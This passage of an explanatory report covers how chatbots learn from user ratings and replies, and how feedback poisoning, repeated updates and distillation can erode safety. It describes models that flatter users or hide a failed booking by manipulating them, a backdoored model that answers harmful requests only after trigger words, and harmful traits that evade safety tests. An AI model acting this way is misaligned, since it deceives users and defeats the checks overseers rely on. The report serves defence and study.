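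As with Composer, feedback is more reliable about faults users can see. A thumbs-up for advice about a divorce is weak evidence that the advice was sound. Negative ratings can also mislead, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave lower ratings to answers that criticised them. If a developer penalised every answer that got a thumbs-down, the model would learn to avoid honest criticism as well as mistakes.

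### Delayed ratings and long-term outcomes

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to ask for a rating later, after people have seen what the answer led to. Anthropic's data support this approach for actions that people come to regret, since approval was low once they showed regret. But people who had adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, and waiting longer won't correct those ratings if they never find out that the belief is false.

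In the booking experiment, a traveller who believed the lie would discover it when they tried to use the ticket, so a rating given after the trip would penalise the lie. But a traveller whom the model had talked out of the trip might never learn that the booking tool had failed, and might even be grateful for the advice. A delayed rating could then favour the subtler manipulation, much as the filter did.

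Delay also causes practical problems. Fewer people answer a question about last month's conversation, and those who have left the service may not answer at all. If someone has had 40 conversations in the meantime, it is hard to know which one led to the outcome. The model may also have changed by then, as it may have when bugs surface late in accepted code.

Measuring outcomes directly avoids asking people to judge answers, but the choice of outcome matters. Return visits would be a poor measure of advice, because the agreeable model in Cheng and colleagues' study made people more willing to return but less willing to repair their relationships. Better measures would be whether a quarrel ended well or whether the user kept other sources of support. These are harder to observe and more private, and many things besides the chatbot affect them.

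Long-term outcomes seem better suited to testing a model before release than to training it. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to two versions and, some weeks later, ask them about their lives. Random assignment would account for most other influences on their answers. A few thousand answers might be enough to detect a large difference, though far too few to train a model. Keeping the results out of the reward also gives the model less chance to learn to manipulate them.

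### Separate rewards for honesty and rules for reading approval

Another remedy is to score honesty separately from approval, which works best when there is a record to check the answer against. If the booking tool returned an error, a program can check whether the answer mentions it, regardless of whether the user approved. The check has to cover omissions as well as false statements, or the model can pass by changing the subject. Personal advice rarely comes with such a record, but a judge can still check whether the answer considered the other person's point of view. The agreeable answers in Cheng and colleagues' study did this less often.

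Adding the two scores would let approval make up for dishonesty. Counting approval only for answers that first pass an honesty check would prevent this, as Han and colleagues proposed for hearts and helpfulness. However, Williams and colleagues tested filters that worked in a similar way, and their mixed results show that such a check depends on the judge's accuracy, since a model trained to win approval will tend to learn to produce whatever the judge misses.

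Developers can also write down how they will interpret feedback before a favourable result tempts them to interpret it differently. Their rules might treat approval as evidence about tone and clarity but not about truth, or exclude thumbs-up ratings from training in conversations about health crises and relationships. They might also require someone to investigate when ratings rise while honesty scores fall.

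Written principles do little unless they affect decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, but no pre-release test enforced this. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a filter with written principles did no better overall than the other filters. OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a release goes further, because it covers cases where users like a version that expert testers distrust. In April, OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, but under the new policy those doubts could be enough to stop the release.

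## Users who corrupt the feedback on purpose

People who give a thumbs-up to flattering advice usually mean it. In feedback poisoning, the feedback is false on purpose.

An ordinary user controls their own prompts, ratings and replies, but not the model's answers or other people's ratings. With that access, an attacker might try to spread a false story, promote a product, make generated code less secure, or embarrass the company. The attack mainly affects the attacker's own copy of the model if feedback changes only that copy, but it can reach everyone if the developer pools feedback to train a shared model.

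Some attackers may want other people's data instead. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on conversations from many contributors. An attacker added 50 harmless-looking examples to about 5,000 others, then questioned the fine-tuned model. The share of other contributors' maths questions that Qwen2.5-14B reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

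### Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that people could talk to on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The evidence that users taught Tay to be offensive is weak, although it has that reputation. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything a user told it to repeat, which requires no learning, and that users also tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements.

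Tay's website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But an early Microsoft statement, quoted by the Eticas Foundation, said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft later apologised and blamed a "specific vulnerability", but didn't explain what it was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. The incident is good evidence that people will organise to make a chatbot misbehave, but these accounts don't establish whether users poisoned Tay's training.

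Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 learned from conversations with users after they had ended. Meta put it on a public website for adults in the US in August 2022 and planned to train it in successive large batches (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the updated version, BlenderBot 3x. The paper classes a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 26% of 228,000 conversations met this definition.

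Hostile users often gave honest feedback. In adversarial conversations, paid annotators approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those without feedback. In standard conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes from adversarial conversations were somewhat less informative, but discarding them all would lose useful data.

### False ratings that change a shared model

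*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a shared model with prompts and ratings alone. The simulated attacker used prompts that led the model to give a false or harmful answer some of the time, and rated those answers positively. The researchers mixed 200 of these poisoned examples with 1,800 from a public preference dataset, which stood in for feedback from honest users. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on this mixture with KTO, which uses ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

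When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about a made-up animal, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

However, the model seldom repeated the false claims in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the attacker's claims. Insecure code was easier to introduce. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood.

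*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. After DPO training on data in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs but produced such answers less reliably on new prompts. The attacker in that study supplied a dataset that the developer adopted, and so had more control than an ordinary user has.

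The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments did not closely resemble a commercial service. They used 7-billion-parameter models and simulated feedback, without the safeguards a company might have. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The team also prompted GPT-5, a much stronger model, to produce the attacker's text, and it did so 43% of the time. That makes the first step of the attack plausible for newer models, but the team didn't train GPT-5 on the results.

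### How many false ratings an attacker needs

Hillel and colleagues found a measurable effect with only 100 poisoned examples. When they mixed these with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Some theory suggests the opposite. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. They also analyse an attacker who reverses existing preference labels, much as a dishonest user would do when asked to compare two answers. In a simplified version of DPO, the attacker must reverse at least

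$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

labels to make training end exactly at a chosen policy. Here g† is the gradient of the DPO loss on the honest data, measured at the attacker's target, and β is the usual DPO setting. The gradient measures how strongly honest data would pull the model away from the target, and each reversed label can offset at most 2β of that pull.

The two findings may be compatible. The pull is summed over all the honest comparisons, so collecting twice as many similar ones roughly doubles it. But if hardly any of the honest data concern the attacker's topic, collecting more of the same adds little resistance. Hillel and colleagues likewise suggest that clean feedback failed to cancel the poison because it was mostly about other topics.

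### Ratings and written replies

Because ratings are rare, a determined attacker can have influence far beyond their share of conversations. If ordinary users rate one message in 1,000, as with hearts on Meta's chatbot, 200 false ratings count as much as all the ratings on 200,000 ordinary messages. But each rating is only one number for a whole answer, and the model has to write something false before the attacker can reward it.

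Written replies have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, any exchange with a follow-up message can contribute to training, so an attacker's messages make up a smaller share of the data. But each reply has more influence, because the method uses it to assign credit to each token of the answer separately.

Suppose the model correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and a user replies that it is Sydney. If the reply lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.30, that token gets a credit of −1.15, while the credits for the surrounding words may stay close to zero. The attacker has targeted a single fact without the model ever having to write "Sydney". If the model gives more weight to its prior knowledge than to the reply, the probability might fall only to 0.94, for a credit of −0.01.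 An obvious lie may therefore have little effect, but a false claim that the model can't check, such as one about a new product or a local event, could have much more.

Nobody has measured how hostile users affect this kind of training. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can't by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. They mention, only as a possibility, that the hindsight policy's prompt could include principles for interpreting what users say. Their personalisation tests showed that user replies can change a model quickly when other feedback doesn't dilute them.

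### Weighting users by reliability

A developer can give less weight to users whose feedback often looks wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a small task where a classifier learned from users' labels to recognise unsafe language. They trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the remaining labels, and treated labels that didn't match the predictions as suspicious. The table shows the final classifier's error rate. In the last two columns, half the users were trolls.

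| Method | All users honest | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls submit only unsafe text, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best against trolls who reversed labels, and it did little harm when every user was honest. Against trolls who consistently labelled unsafe text as safe, every removal method did worse than ordinary training. When the method removed only suspicious labels, 71% of the data it discarded was honest. The models used to judge the labels had presumably learned from the trolls' labels too.

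The benefit was smaller with real users. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues removed users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, which raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on paid annotations reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The test somewhat favoured paid annotations because annotators had also labelled the test examples. Annotators rated 94.4% of the final chatbot's replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, but the final chatbot also relied on paid annotations and safety datasets, not just users' ratings.

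Reliability scores can also penalise the users who know most. A specialist who keeps correcting a common misconception will disagree with the model often, just as a troll does. The scores require several ratings from each person, but many people leave one or none. Attackers can behave well until the system trusts them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for knowledge bases maintained by AI agents, gives new accounts the lowest weight but calls the waiting period a weak barrier against patient attackers.

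### Capping each account's influence

A simpler defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can count towards an update. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a coordinated group. Each of the group's accounts leaves 1,000 ratings, all on one topic, such as a little-used software library. The other 99,900 accounts belong to honest users who leave one rating each, and only 10 of those ratings concern that topic.

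| Ratings counted per account | Group's share of all ratings | Group's share on the little-used library |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 99.99% |
| At most 10 | 1% | 99% |
| At most 1 | 0.1% | 91% |

A cap of 10 ratings per account cuts the group's share of all ratings from half to about 1%. The group still supplies 1,000 of the 1,010 ratings on its chosen topic, and 100 of 110 under the strictest cap, because few honest accounts have rated that topic. Even 1% of all ratings may be too much, since roughly that share of examples was poisoned in the test where Zephyr-7B still chose false financial news 73% of the time.

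The developer could wait to train on feedback about a topic until enough established accounts have provided some. But this would slow learning on specialised subjects, where users are most likely to know things the developer doesn't. It also requires a way to sort feedback into topics, and attackers could look for gaps in that system.

A cap per account also does little if one user can create many accounts. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes, has faced a similar problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in simulations that around a thousand votes could alter the site's rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough, even when added to a record of about 1.7 million. These attacks changed rankings rather than a model's training,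 but they show that a large total gives limited protection against votes aimed at one target. The site's developers have used or planned rate limits, bot detection and logins. These measures make fake accounts harder to create and use, though compulsory logins may also put off honest users.

### Comparing users with one another

Developers can also reduce the effect of extreme feedback by using a median instead of an average. If nine users give politeness a weight of 1 and a tenth claims a weight of 100, the average is 10.9 but the median is still 1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proposes a version of this for reward models. It also proves that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage to an existing RLHF method by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

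The method estimates each person's preferences separately before taking the median, so it needs enough feedback from every person. Under further assumptions, it leaves people little to gain from lying. With k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

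A median also fails when attackers are the majority, as they are on the little-used library. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this in a system where several participants trained a shared model. When 60% of the participants were coordinated fakes, the median shifted to their values. Another defence, which ignored participants with suspiciously similar updates, worked against fakes that sent identical updates. But when the fakes adapted their updates to avoid detection, five fakes among 15 participants eventually received all the weight.

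### Filtering and automatic checks

Filters can remove feedback that contains obvious abuse or contradicts a reliable source, but they are less useful when each example looks harmless. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tested missed most of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score was 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example with no false alarms.

A language model used to filter feedback can also remove honest corrections. Automated judges tend to undervalue what users say, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that this bias was stronger when their tests included creative writing. A filter with the same bias would discard feedback about personal taste, which the developer can't easily get elsewhere. The judge also needs clean training data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model trained on poisoned human labels passed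 its bias on to a larger model that learned from its judgements.

Developers can instead use training methods that tolerate some wrong labels. But according to the overview in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), existing methods for stored preference data have mostly addressed random errors and changes in the data. An attacker's errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out the way random errors do.

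If a program can check an answer, the developer may not need users' ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning because its rewards come from fixed rules. The protection comes from the rules rather than GRPO itself, so false replies could still affect OpenClaw-RL, which uses GRPO with scores based on users' replies. Fixed rules work better for code and maths than for tone or advice.

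### Keeping personal updates separate

The most direct way to stop one user from changing everyone's model is to keep each person's updates in a separate copy of the model, or in notes that only that person's assistant reads. Coordinated accounts then gain nothing from outnumbering honest users. But people also lose the benefit of one another's corrections, which simulated users had when they shared a model in the OpenClaw-RL tests.

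Separation also doesn't prevent someone from training their own copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. A personal assistant can go wrong even without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that ordinary conversations can gradually distort the information an agent stores about its user and change how it later handles security. The paper's proposed defense, which checks each change before the agent saves it and undoes the dangerous ones, reduced the problem with all four models tested. A developer could apply similar checks to personal weight updates, but a weight change is much harder to inspect than a written note.

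## Checking and anchoring a model that keeps changing

The results of a safety test apply to one set of weights. If a developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, about 34 versions appear in a week. Experts who spend that week testing the first version will report on a model that nobody uses any more. Their results may not hold for the current version, because updates often change safety behaviour, even when nobody has poisoned the data.

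### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through the data. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 250 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data lowered the share to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

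Those models are old, and plain fine-tuning changes a model more than some newer methods do. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or coding, then measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and sycophancy. Fine-tuning shifted the results by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The fine-tuning changes were about evenly split between improvements and losses, so an overall safety score could stay level while individual behaviours changed a lot. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that this kind of reinforcement learning preserved or improved safety.

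That result may not apply to learning from users. A reward for correct maths has little to do with refusals, but users react to refusals directly and rarely reward them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in their tests that on-policy training on friendly replies made a model comply with more harmful requests, even though the simulated users had praised its refusals.

Training on automatically generated tasks can also make a model less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied models that write their own coding problems and learn by solving them. Safety scores fell in every model they tested. In two models that they checked every ten updates, the scores declined gradually. Some of the models had not been trained as assistants, so a finished chatbot might be affected differently.

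An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. When Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B store lessons from earlier tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A developer therefore has to test the agent together with its stored lessons.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to fine-tuning and measured how much behaviour still changed in two of their models:

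| Weight on the penalty | Average change, in percentage points | Measurements that clearly changed, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

With a penalty, nobody has to list the behaviours worth keeping. But the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, and some improvements from fine-tuning shrank as its weight increased.

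A KL penalty can also miss changes that matter. As Luo and colleagues argued about forgetting, a penalty measured on the current prompts is little evidence of how the model has changed on other prompts. The penalty can also stay small when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If a model goes from complying with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time to 2%, a twentyfold increase, the KL divergence on that choice is only about 0.04.

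Keeping the original reference, as developers almost always do according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), can become a hindrance over a long series of updates. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that the divergence can become extremely large when the best answer is one that the old reference would almost never give. One solution is to make each new version the reference for the next round. If every round reaches its optimum, *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives the update as

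$$\pi_{k+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_k(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_n(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_0 is the original model and π_n is the model after n rounds with the same reward. This is the policy that a single run would reach with the penalty weight β divided by n.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. Suppose also that the reward model mistakenly scores compliance β/2 higher than refusal. The table shows how often the model complies after each number of rounds.

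| Rounds | Original model stays the reference | Each version becomes the next reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 60% |

With a moving reference, no single round has a KL divergence above about 0.03, but the tenth version's divergence from the original is about 2.1. Reaching that version would take about two days at five hours per round. Meta's ceiling on each release's win rate also fails to limit the total change over many releases.

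Moving the reference still has benefits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference gave better results than using a weaker penalty from the start. A developer could use a recent version as the reference, separately measure the distance from the last fully tested version, and pause updates when that distance passes a limit.

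### What a fixed teacher restores, and what it passes on

An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher in on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab used this method to recover instruction following, and Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that it can repair safety too. They fine-tuned models to give harmful answers, then distilled from a well-behaved teacher on ordinary prompts that weren't chosen to cover safety. The rate of harmful answers fell nearly to what it was before the fine-tuning.

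A related approach is to match the original model's token probabilities during training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on several harmless tasks in a row. It largely prevented the loss of safety. On average, it lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5.4 percentage points but raised unnecessary refusals by 5.1 points.

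Distillation also copies the teacher's faults. If users' corrections have taught a model to stop inventing sources, distilling from a version that still invented them could bring the fault back. A developer can test for a known fault like this one, but a teacher can also pass on traits that nobody has noticed.

The best-known evidence comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the earlier paper's method. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats, and have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those answers. The student can end up with the same preference, even though the training data never mention cats. Harmful tendencies can spread this way too.

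In that experiment the teacher wrote the training text, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes it. Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation also passes on traits. They believe this is the first such test for harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers to give harmful answers about medicine or sport, then used them to train fresh copies of the original model. The table shows how often these students gave coherent but harmful answers. For comparison, the rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

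| Training method | Harmless prompts on many subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation passed on more of the harmful behaviour than fine-tuning did, except with maths problems. In a related test with Qwen3-14B, filtering out the student's harmful answers before each update discarded 15% to 20% of the samples but didn't reduce the effect. Inspecting the training text is therefore not enough, because the behaviour can pass through the teacher's scores.

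In these tests, the student and teacher started from the same model, as they do when a developer distils from an earlier version. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also used on-policy distillation to transfer a preference for an animal between small models with different starting weights. When the student and teacher were the same model, some of the preference passed even after the team removed animal names from the loss.

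Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm when it helped achieve a goal, and another to avoid that risk. Each version then acted as a teacher, scoring student models' answers to ordinary knowledge questions. In later test scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28.4% of the time after training with the risk-accepting teacher and 35.8% after training with the risk-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, which is from a different model family, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

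Standard safety tests might not detect this. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned students on the two teachers' written answers, the students did not differ consistently on two benchmarks of harmful requests, even though they chose differently in the risk scenarios. Further training on preference pairs made the students more cautious without removing the teacher's influence.

Some traits don't pass through on-policy distillation. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a teacher had instructions to use only Spanish. The student didn't pick up Spanish from on-policy training with reverse KL, though it did with most other methods. A student that almost never writes Spanish gives the teacher almost no Spanish tokens to reward. On-policy distillation may therefore block obvious habits the student lacks while passing on subtler preferences among answers it already gives. Developers are more likely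 to overlook those preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that someone who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what to test for, and proposes a way to search for such traits without naming them first.

A developer can instead show the teacher written safety principles, but *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) found that such teachers can lead students to give short, overly cautious answers. The paper reports better results when the teacher first gets extra training.

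### Tests, staged release and rollback

A protected test set contains prompts that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between versions. It catches known faults well if the developer compares each version with the right baseline. Suppose a model complies with 10% of 500 harmful requests and each update adds one percentage point. The difference between two versions' results has a standard error of about 2 points if they vary independently, so the change from any single update would be too small to look alarming. But after 20 updates, the model would comply with 30%. Comparing every version with the last fully tested one would reveal the trend.

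Repeated attempts can also undermine the test. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

A test set gives little evidence about behaviour it doesn't cover. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting with benchmarks for instruction following, chat and general knowledge, so their good results don't show that the model still refused harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed how someone could deliberately evade testing. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when three particular words followed. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer 4.2% of the time on an ordinary test and 63.3% of the time when the words were added.

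In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Their conversations can reveal faults that test writers didn't anticipate, but detecting rare harm takes a lot of data. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong and a new version doubles that rate. With 100,000 conversations on each version, the developer would expect 10 cases on the old one and 20 on the new one, but that difference could easily be chance. A million conversations on each would make the increase clear, if the developer can recognise the cases. Staged release is also poor at catching faults that users like, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test favoured a sycophantic model.

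Monitoring can continue after the full release and catch sudden changes, such as Composer's drop in edits. It can also begin during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) estimates risk throughout fine-tuning, using either a judge or the model's internal activity, and restricts updates accordingly. The method preserved safety in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but it depends on the estimator detecting the danger.

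Rollback limits how long a fault lasts once someone has found it. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took 24 hours, long enough for almost five of Composer's update cycles. Restoring old weights doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. The developer also has to remove the faulty version's conversations from the training logs, or training on them may bring the same behaviour back in the next update.

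### One shared model or an adapter for each user

Separate updates for each user limit the damage from poisoned feedback, and they don't require a full copy of the model per user. A developer could keep the shared model fixed and give each user their own set of LoRA weights, called an adapter. If each adapter took 50 megabytes, a million of them would need 50 terabytes, which is manageable for a large company.

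Testing the adapters is much harder. Running 500 safety prompts on a million adapters would produce 500 million answers, and the developer would have to repeat the tests as the adapters changed. Each update to the shared model would create a million new combinations of model and adapter to test. Staged release offers little help, because there is no larger group of users waiting for the same adapter.

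The developer could test a random sample of adapters, but this could miss many faulty ones. Even if all 3,000 adapters in a sample passed, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That would be 1,000 faulty adapters in a million, and they might belong to the people most at risk, like the 2% of users whom the model targeted in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

It would be better to measure every adapter's KL divergence from the shared model on a short set of sensitive prompts, then test the adapters that diverge most. This would miss small but dangerous changes, so the random sample would still be needed. Adapters may also be prone to inheriting hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, the kind LoRA uses, although Tang and colleagues also observed it when training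 all of a model's weights.

### Consent, memorised chats and deletion

Training on conversations can expose what people wrote, as it did with contributors' maths questions in Furukawa and Oprea's tests. Removing names reduces the risk, but an account of an unusual illness or family dispute may still identify someone. The account may also be about a relative or colleague who never agreed to its use.

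WildChat's contributors specifically agreed to publication, but consent for a commercial chatbot is usually part of its general terms. In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced these rules for people with Free, Pro and Max accounts:

| Situation | Anthropic's 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| The user allows training | Anthropic may train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and keeps them for up to five years |
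| The user doesn't allow training | The existing 30-day retention period applies |
| The user deletes a chat | Anthropic won't use it for future training |
| The user submits feedback on an answer | Anthropic keeps the feedback for up to five years |

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that Anthropic had previously trained on users' chats only if they opted in. Under the new terms, it could do so unless they opted out. The change didn't apply to business accounts or to developers using Claude through Anthropic's API.

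How the terms treat feedback matters most for a system that learns from ratings. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, a third-party summary, opting out of training doesn't cover conversations that the user gives feedback on or that Anthropic flags for safety review. Someone who has opted out might therefore make a chat available for training by clicking thumbs-down. A notice beside the button would make this clearer than a clause in the terms does.

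Deletion is also less complete than users may expect, because excluding a chat from future training doesn't remove its effect on existing weights. With a five-hour update cycle, the model may already have trained on a chat that a user deletes the next day, and every later version would build on that update. To remove the chat's influence exactly, the developer would have to return to a version from before the chat and repeat all the later updates without it. Saved versions kept as teachers or for rollback may also contain traces of it.

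Personal adapters make deletion much simpler. If the shared model has never trained on a user's chats, the developer can delete the adapter and the stored conversations without retraining anything.
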